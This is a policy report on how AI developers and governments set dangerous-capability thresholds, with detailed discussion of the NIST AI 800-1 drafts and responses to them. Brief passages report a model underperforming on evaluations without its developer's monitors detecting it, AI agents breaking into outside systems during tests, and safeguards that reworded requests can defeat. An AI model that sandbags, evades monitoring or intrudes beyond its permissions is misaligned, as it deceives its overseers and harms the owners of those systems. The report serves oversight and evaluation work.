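These results are strong evidence of an unusual ability, but they don't by themselves show that Astra meets the definition. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover only a few kinds of software, so OpenAI had to judge whether Astra could do the same elsewhere. Given the harm a missed danger could cause, it was reasonable to treat the model as Critical without testing it on power grids or banks.

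The company then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to get past its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. These figures exclude the effect of any filters or account monitoring. OpenAI also made Astra more cautious with high-risk accounts and at first limited its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defending computer systems.

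OpenAI released the model on September 3, 27 days after the first warning. The company itself had judged that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. The refusal rate alone does not show that the safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that when researchers instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations, it could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. Astra may not do this without instruction, but the result makes low scores from similar models weaker evidence that a capability is absent, which is a problem for future threshold decisions.

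OpenAI said in August that it would revise its framework. By November, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had added safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. It had also added a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

A developer can also act without a threshold. On November 30, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the purpose was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Anthropic had clarified in April that its policy left it free to pause whenever it saw fit. This freedom is useful when a danger fits no threshold, but outsiders cannot predict when a company will use it.

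### What developers disclose about their tests

Outsiders can judge a threshold decision only if the developer describes its tests in enough detail. STREAM, a reporting standard published in 2025, lists what a model report should disclose about chemical and biological evaluations. According to Gupta and colleagues, STREAM found that no report met all the criteria. A company could have run good tests and still failed, because the criteria concern disclosure.

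Reports have since become longer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate sections on threat modelling, elicitation, outside testing and deliberate underperformance. A report can cover these subjects without meeting the STREAM criteria, though, and the 2025 finding can't show whether the newest reports meet them.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

Training compute gives lawmakers a way to decide which models to regulate before anyone has tested them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOPs. California and New York use a threshold of 10^26. The revoked 2023 US executive order also used 10^26 for most models, but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

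A training-compute threshold is a crude capability forecast, based on the assumption that models above it are more likely to be dangerous than those below it. Its advantage is that a developer can calculate a model's compute from its training plans. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 9 × 10^24 FLOPs, just below the European threshold of 10^25. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just above the threshold, although its abilities would hardly differ.

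A forecast based on training compute can be wrong in both directions. A large model may have no skills that matter for weapons or hacking, while a smaller one may gain them from specialised data, better training methods or a stronger model's answers. A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as developers learn to get more from the same amount of compute.

The laws account for some of these errors. In Europe, a developer can argue that a model above the compute threshold lacks high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission can designate models below it. California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Starting in 2027, a state agency there must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. A compute threshold works best as a reason to test a model, because it provides little information about which safeguards the model needs.

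### Europe, California and New York

| Measure | Main requirements | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose AI code of practice | Forecast future risk levels, evaluate models, set acceptance criteria and reduce risks | Voluntary; the underlying legal duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report risk assessments for new models | In force since January 1, 2026 |
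| New York's RAISE Act | Similar published framework and reports, with faster reporting of incidents | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

The EU code uses forecasting most directly. A developer that signs it must define levels of risk in terms of capabilities, and estimate when it will have a model above the highest level its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. The developer must also evaluate its models, include a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and normally involve independent outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's duties to evaluate models and reduce serious risks.

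California's SB 53 puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must explain how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't prescribe a test or require an explicit forecast. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

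These measures rely largely on thresholds that companies choose, and none sets a score at which a developer must stop. They can still make a company answerable for what it has published. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the framework it has published, which gives companies a reason to be careful about what they promise. OpenAI has written a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Anthropic also handles legal definitions such as California's outside its main policy. A company could therefore keep its more ambitious goals in a document that regulators do not enforce.

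### Federal access and the White House Accord

Most US federal measures are formally voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is long enough to run existing automated tests but too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework,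 according to The Information. Developers and the public therefore have no published threshold for which test results might lead the government to delay a model.

On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

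## The NIST draft guidelines and the responses to them

Companies set most of their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the US government has published none for its tests of new models. Its most detailed public advice on misuse risk is NIST AI 800-1, a set of voluntary guidelines for forecasting, measuring and reducing that risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then NIST's centre for testing AI models, wrote two drafts of the guidelines. Commenters disagreed with the institute on points including how firmly to recommend untested methods and how much developers should publish.

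### From an executive order to an unfinished draft

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines for testing dual-use foundation models, including procedures for red-teaming. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, so its new institute took on the work. According to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the institute released the first draft on July 26, 2024, 270 days after the order was signed. The draft was one of five products the department announced in response to the order.

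NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* reports that more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent comments on the first draft. The institute published a second, much longer draft on January 15, 2025, and invited comments until March 15. President Trump revoked the executive order five days after the second draft's release, but the institute had also cited the National AI Initiative Act and an October 2024 national security memorandum as bases for the guidelines. The comment period stayed open, and the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, sent its response on March 14.

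The institute has since changed its name twice, most recently to CAISSI. NIST does not appear to have published a final version of the guidelines. In March 2026, NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page under the institute's old name, still listed the second draft, with a comment deadline that had passed a year earlier.

### The seven objectives

In the second draft, the institute asks developers to meet seven objectives:

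1. Before building a model, forecast its capabilities, write threat profiles and estimate how likely and how harmful each kind of misuse would be.
2. Decide which protections those capabilities would require, and plan the time and resources to build them.
3. Where necessary, secure the model against theft by outsiders or insiders.
4. Test the model's capabilities and red-team its safeguards.
5. Add safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and choose whether and how to release the model.
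6. Watch for misuse after release, respond to it, and make it easy for people to report problems.
7. Publish reports on the risks and how the developer manages them.

Each objective comes with suggested practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and a list of documents that could show whether the developer did so. Under the sixth objective, for example, the institute recommends a policy of not suing or banning outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure rules. The document listed for this recommendation is the policy itself. A developer can use a different practice if it keeps similar records and explains why its approach works at least as well.

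The U.S. AI Safety Institute also lists seven challenges that limit what any developer can achieve. It warns that capabilities relevant to misuse are hard to predict and that test results may not carry over to the real world. The other five are that a general-purpose model has many possible uses, attackers need other things besides the model, imitating attackers safely is difficult, experts are scarce and safeguards are brittle. For example, a model trained to refuse a request may comply if someone rewords it.

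The guidelines' objectives depend on one another. A developer's forecast determines which protections it plans and affects whether it should build a model that would be dangerous if stolen. The institute therefore asks developers to base some of their most important decisions on an estimate it describes as difficult to make. It recommends measuring capabilities more often when the forecast is uncertain, which helps with later decisions but not with the decision to start training.

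### Differences between the drafts

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First steps | Write threat profiles, assess their impact, then estimate capabilities | Forecast capabilities, then write threat profiles and assess the risk |
| Acceptable risk | Set a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match expected capabilities to protections, considering the developer's own risk tolerance |
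| Red teams | Rely on outside experts who are independent of the developer | Consider independence along with expertise, range of perspectives and incentives |
| Release | Release only if the risk is adequately managed; otherwise consider changing, delaying or cancelling the release | If the risk can't be adequately managed, consider changing or delaying the release |
| Margin of safety | A gap between the estimated risk and the risk the developer accepts | A gap between the estimated risk and the risk in the real world |
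| Other companies and groups | A short paragraph | Advice for eight groups |
| Appendices | Glossary and safeguards | Also measurement methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse |

NIST's list of key updates includes the new appendices, the advice for other groups, a clearer emphasis on marginal risk and changes for open models. It omits the removal of the thresholds, which may be the most important change for anyone who wants to check a developer's decisions. The U.S. AI Safety Institute had originally asked developers to state which level of risk they considered unacceptable and to halt development if the risk from theft exceeded it.

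The change also affects the margin of safety. Suppose a developer scores risk from 0 to 100, accepts no more than 50, and thinks its tests could understate the risk by 15 points. Under the first draft, it would release a model only if the measured risk was 35 or less. Under the second, it would add 15 points to the measured risk but have no stated limit to compare the result with. The institute still asks for a record showing that the risks of a release were within the developer's tolerance, so a careful developer would need some limit anyway. But the institute no longer asks developers to write down a limit for each threat profile beforehand.

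The second draft is also less strict about red teams. A developer that relied on its own staff would have gone against a recommendation in the first draft, but under the second it could argue that it had considered independence and that its staff's expertise mattered more.

### What to compare a model with

In the first draft, the institute told developers to consider how much a model would help an attacker compared with other tools available to the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry-supported nonprofit whose members include leading AI developers, pointed out that this was close to a definition of marginal risk, although the institute had not used the term, and asked whether the institute meant to adopt that approach. The Forum gave the example of dangerous information that both a search engine and an AI system can retrieve, where the important question is what the AI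 system adds.

The Forum considered marginal risk appropriate for major threats to public safety, such as chemical and biological weapons, but not for every kind of harm. For a harm such as biased output, it thought that whether a system is biased at all could matter more than whether it is more biased than the alternatives.

The institute now uses the term explicitly in its second draft, which applies to the "additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". Under the draft, developers should measure this risk against existing tools, including other AI models, and update their estimates when conditions outside the company change.

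The institute does not fix the baseline at any date, however, so the problem of a baseline that rises with every release remains.

### How much to publish about tests

The first draft recommended that developers describe each test in enough detail for others to repeat it, because outsiders can't check a result without knowing how the developer got it. It also recommended that developers publish their methods and results, leaving out details that would endanger the public.

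The Frontier Model Forum agreed that openness was important but wanted the institute to warn more clearly about its dangers. Published test material could give malicious users dangerous information or help them get around safeguards. It could also end up in the training data of later models, which would inflate their scores. The Forum suggested publishing some of the prompts and data and withholding the rest, much as FutureHouse did with LAB-Bench.

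In the second draft, the institute says that developers may need to limit what they share outside the company and could give sensitive details only to national security authorities. It also warns against sharing some threat profiles widely. But it still asks developers to describe each test well enough for others to repeat it, and now lists prompts, settings and the models used for grading among the details to include.

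These requests conflict when the prompts are dangerous. A developer could keep a full record internally, publish a summary and let a trusted outsider see the rest, but the institute doesn't say who should decide what is too dangerous to publish. Without an outside check, a developer could cite danger as the reason for withholding either a dangerous question or a badly designed test.

### Testing the model and the product

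Customers usually use a model as part of a product, and the Frontier Model Forum noted that the product may have safeguards the model itself lacks, such as software that automatically adds text to each prompt to strengthen the model's protections. The Forum wanted the institute to explain the difference between a model and a system, and recommended testing both. The two results can differ greatly, as they do for Claude Fable 5.1 on hacking tests.

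The institute now recommends testing capabilities during training, after training and once the model is part of a product. For red-teaming, it suggests testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards and inside the finished product. Developers should then estimate the "residual risk", the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

This advice covers most of what the Forum asked for, but the institute still doesn't define the boundary between a model and a system. That boundary matters when several companies build one product. If a developer tests its model with a filter, and a customer later removes the filter and connects the model to software tools, the developer's test results no longer apply to the product. The institute asks developers to tell customers what steps to take, and tells customers to use this information as a starting point, but it does not say which of them must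 test the final combination.

### Who counts as an expert

The first draft recommended consulting outside experts about threat profiles but did not say what kind of experts. The Frontier Model Forum asked whether the institute meant scientists in particular. For threats involving synthetic biology, the Forum recommended consulting people with formal training in several fields, including microbiologists, virologists and others with PhDs and laboratory experience.

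Scientists can judge whether a model's advice would work, but they may know little about who would want to use it. The institute's new appendix on chemical and biological misuse adds a role for government agencies, which hold sensitive information about past incidents and possible attackers. It suggests that agencies provide suitable threat profiles and that developers test how a model would affect the barriers described in those profiles. Scientific experts would help analyse how a model might improve different actors' abilities.

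This division of work makes sense, but it requires the government to share information it normally restricts. The institute still does not say in its main text which qualifications an expert needs, how many experts to consult or what to do when they disagree. In the trial forecasts of 2025, virologists and superforecasters disagreed by more than 20 percentage points on what share of novices would succeed, so a developer's choice of experts could have changed its estimate of the risk.

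### Recommending methods that don't yet work well

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which has nearly 400 member companies, sent its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) on the last day of the first comment period. SIIA was concerned that NIST recommended practices without recognising the limits of methods for measuring misuse risk. It wanted NIST to provide technical guidance where it existed and label practices without such guidance "aspirational". It also objected that the first draft treated all dual-use models alike.

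A label of this kind could help a small developer tell routine recommendations from those that are still research problems, because the list doesn't distinguish them. The advice to run cheap automated tests first is easy to follow because many such tests exist. The advice to establish that safeguards work before relying on them is harder to follow, because the institute says that few techniques can show whether safeguards are adequate in real conditions.

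The institute made changes that partly addressed SIIA's comments, though it did not say that the comments prompted them. It added a note that the state of the science may make some objectives hard to achieve fully, in which case the practices may only help a developer make progress towards them. It also advised developers to allow for the immaturity of some measurement methods, and said that the practices might vary with a developer's size and resources. The new appendix on measurement describes different kinds of test and the conclusions each can support.

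But the institute did not label individual practices by how well they work. It also changed the first draft's "aspirational outcome", its term for each objective, to "target outcome", although SIIA would have liked to see the word "aspirational" more often. The Frontier Model Forum took a milder view of the same problem, praising the institute for admitting that the science was immature and asking it to update the practices as knowledge improved. The institute has not updated them since January 2025.

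### Open models and other companies

The first draft concentrated on the company that originally develops a model. It mentioned other groups, such as customers and outside evaluators, but said they were not its focus. In the second draft, the institute gives advice to eight groups:

| Group | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|
| Companies that provide computing power | Protect model weights with physical and computer security |
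| Sites that host models | Set rules against misuse and report evidence of it |
| Companies that adapt or deploy models | Start from the developer's information and reassess the risk of their own product |
| App stores and similar platforms | Add safeguards to the models they offer directly |
| Outside evaluators and auditors | Help define standards and make audits reliable |
| Academic researchers | Develop new safeguards and ways to measure risk |
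| Government agencies | Study sensitive risks in secret and enforce the law |
| Users and the public | Report misuse and flaws |

The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched in 2023 to support open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft. NIST says that the comments as a whole strengthened the guidelines, but it does not say which comments led to which changes.

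NIST says it updated the guidelines so that open-model developers could apply them in proportion to the risk. NIST suggests that such a developer could first offer a model through its own service, study how people use it, and release the weights later. After the release, the developer could collect reports of misuse and work with hosting sites to deal with harmful versions.

The institute also dropped the first draft's recommendation that developers consider other ways to detect patterns of misuse when attackers can run a model on their own computers. The second draft instead recommends working with hosting sites, cloud companies, researchers and the police to track incidents. That may help with harm that becomes visible, such as abusive images on a website, but it would reveal little about someone who privately uses a downloaded model to plan an attack.

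The objectives on monitoring and response therefore provide less protection for open models than for closed ones, and testing before release must compensate. The institute does not say how much larger the margin of safety should be for an open release.

### The order of the work, and risks outside it

In its response to the first draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended rearranging the objectives to follow a model's life, from an assessment before training to an analysis after an incident. This order would help a developer see which tasks it has to finish before starting the next stage.

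The U.S. AI Safety Institute kept its seven objectives in the same order but added a diagram linking them to stages of a model's life. It noted that planning, protection and disclosure may apply at every stage. It also moved the capability forecast to the beginning, ahead of the threat profiles. The new order is more logical if the forecast is good, because a developer can concentrate on threats the model might make worse. If the forecast misses a capability, however, the developer may never profile the corresponding threat. Under the first draft's order, a developer would start with a broad list of threats and might spend time on ones its model could not affect.

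The Institute for Security and Technology had also worked on a lifecycle approach. Its comments on the second draft drew on its earlier reports about malicious use and open models, AI in cybersecurity, and past compliance failures in other fields. A working group of 20 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere contributed to the reports on compliance.

Some organisations wanted guidance on risks other than misuse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, welcomed the first draft in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It also called for future guidance on accidents and misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developer did not intend. The second draft still excludes accidental harm. In October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests,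 NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which gives separate advice on agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take.

### How much risk is too much

The institute never proposed a numerical limit on risk. Its first draft let each developer set its own limits, and the second no longer asks developers to set one for each threat profile. Suppose two companies find that their models raise novices' success at a dangerous task from 5% to 15%. One adds a filter and releases its model, while the other delays release for six months. Both can say they followed the guidelines if they explain their reasoning and keep records.

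NIST has good reasons not to set a numerical threshold. It isn't a regulator, the harm depends on facts that tests can't measure, and scores become outdated quickly. If the institute had chosen 50% on the hacking test Cybench as a warning level in 2024, it would have been useless for comparing the leading models of 2026, which solve nearly all of the test's puzzles.

The first draft offered a workable compromise in which developers would set their own limits in advance and either publish them or show them to selected outsiders. Outsiders could then see whether a developer had changed its limit after an inconvenient result. The second draft's request for the "procedure and criteria" behind a developer's protections could serve the same purpose, but only if the developer makes the criteria specific enough that a test result could fail to meet them.

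### How to forecast, and how to check the forecast

The main forecasting method in the guidelines is comparison with proxy models. The institute gives no formula for using training compute, data or model size, and does not explain how to extend a trend over time. It asks developers to assess their uncertainty but does not ask for a range or a probability. The European code of practice is more demanding, because developers who sign it must estimate when they will reach a higher level of risk.

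This vagueness is partly justified, since a formula that works for one family of models can fail badly for another. But a developer could keep a record of its forecasts and learn from the errors. The first draft recommended the two documents needed for this, the capability estimates from before development and the measurements from afterwards. If a company predicted a score of 30% on a hacking test and the model scored 55%, the error would be 25 percentage points. After several models, outsiders could tell whether the company usually guessed too low and how wide its margin of safety should be.

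In the second draft, the institute no longer pairs these documents. It asks developers for the expected difference between the new model and its proxies, and separately for the results of later tests. It also asks them to compare earlier risk assessments with the proxies' actual impact, when that information is available. Developers could still combine these records to check their forecasts, but the institute does not ask them to calculate or publish the errors.

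### How to relate test scores to harm

The institute recommends comparing the scores of released models with what people have done with those models, to find out what a test score means in practice. If nobody has that information, developers should consider further tests in realistic conditions. The new appendix on measurement distinguishes tests that are realistic enough to show directly what a model could do in the world from tests that support only a comparison with another model or with people.

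The institute does not explain how to turn the comparison into an estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model scored 40% on a hacking test and contributed to 10 known intrusions in a year, while another scored 60% and contributed to 30. A developer wants to estimate the number of intrusions for a new model that scores 80%. The estimate is 50 if each 20-point rise adds 20 intrusions, and 90 if each rise triples the number. But if the second model had three times as many users, the difference in scores may have had no effect on intrusions.

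More data could help separate these explanations, but companies would have to count misuse in the same way and report how many people used each model and how well its safeguards worked. Even then, the method would not work for biological weapons, for which developers would still depend on laboratory trials and expert judgment.

### What NIST has published since

NIST's later work has mostly improved the tests themselves. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the first draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft covers how to choose a test that suits the purpose, run it, and analyse and report the results. NIST says automated tests can't meet every goal of an evaluation but are useful when time, money or expertise is short. It asked commenters which practices were established and which were still emerging, a distinction close to the one SIIA had wanted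 in AI 800-1.

AI 800-2 can help evaluators avoid errors in scores, but by design it does not cover trials with people or set a score that should stop a release. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offers findings on another issue, the reliability of AI agents, which an average score can hide. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest has the same average as one that solves every task half the time, but an attacker who can keep retrying would eventually complete every task with the second.

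A companion report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, deals with the uncertainty in scores. It recommends explicit statistical models, including a type called generalized linear mixed models. A simple model of this type could be

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

Here p is the chance that an AI model answers a question correctly, a is the model's ability, and d is the question's difficulty, which varies randomly between questions. A fuller version can also account for groups of similar questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions in 20 groups of five, and a model scores 50%. If all the questions are independent, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If the questions in each group are so similar that a model gets all five right or all five wrong, the test in effect has only 20 independent questions, and the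 margin is about 22 points. A developer that ignored the groups would be too confident that its model had stayed below a threshold.

Statistics of this kind can show how precisely a test measures an ability, but not how much harm the ability would cause. In July, an international network of government AI institutes published guidance on automated tests that leaves the same gap (NAAIMES, 2026). The guidance does not cover attempts to break safeguards or how to interpret results. For tests of AI agents, it refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents.

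Monitoring after release could supply the missing evidence about harm. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, also known as AI 800-4, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sort monitoring into six categories and place protection against misuse under security. They mainly list problems, such as how little companies share about incidents, and open questions, such as how often to monitor and who should do it. They conclude that validated methods are still at an early stage and report that practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance on field studies and tracking incidents.

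AI 800-4 therefore explains why AI 800-1's advice on comparing tests with real misuse is hard to follow, but it does not solve the problem. Work on AI incidents may eventually help. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants that covered misuse, malfunctions and attacks on AI systems. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) NIST lists evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for future work. If developers recorded incidents in a common format, analysts could begin to compare test scores with the harm from common crimes.

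NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, August 2026), a broader draft, gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments of almost any kind of AI system. It lets each organisation start from its own goals, so it also cannot provide a common limit on misuse risk.

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) discusses the White House's unpublished framework for testing leading models. The framework may contain more specific criteria. Secrecy could stop developers from training models to pass particular tests and keep dangerous details from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the framework answers the questions left open in AI 800-1.

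The centre that wrote the guidelines has less independence than it had in 2024. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. NIST is still consulting the public on evaluation methods. Its draft practices for measuring uplift cover a kind of evidence that AI 800-2 leaves out.
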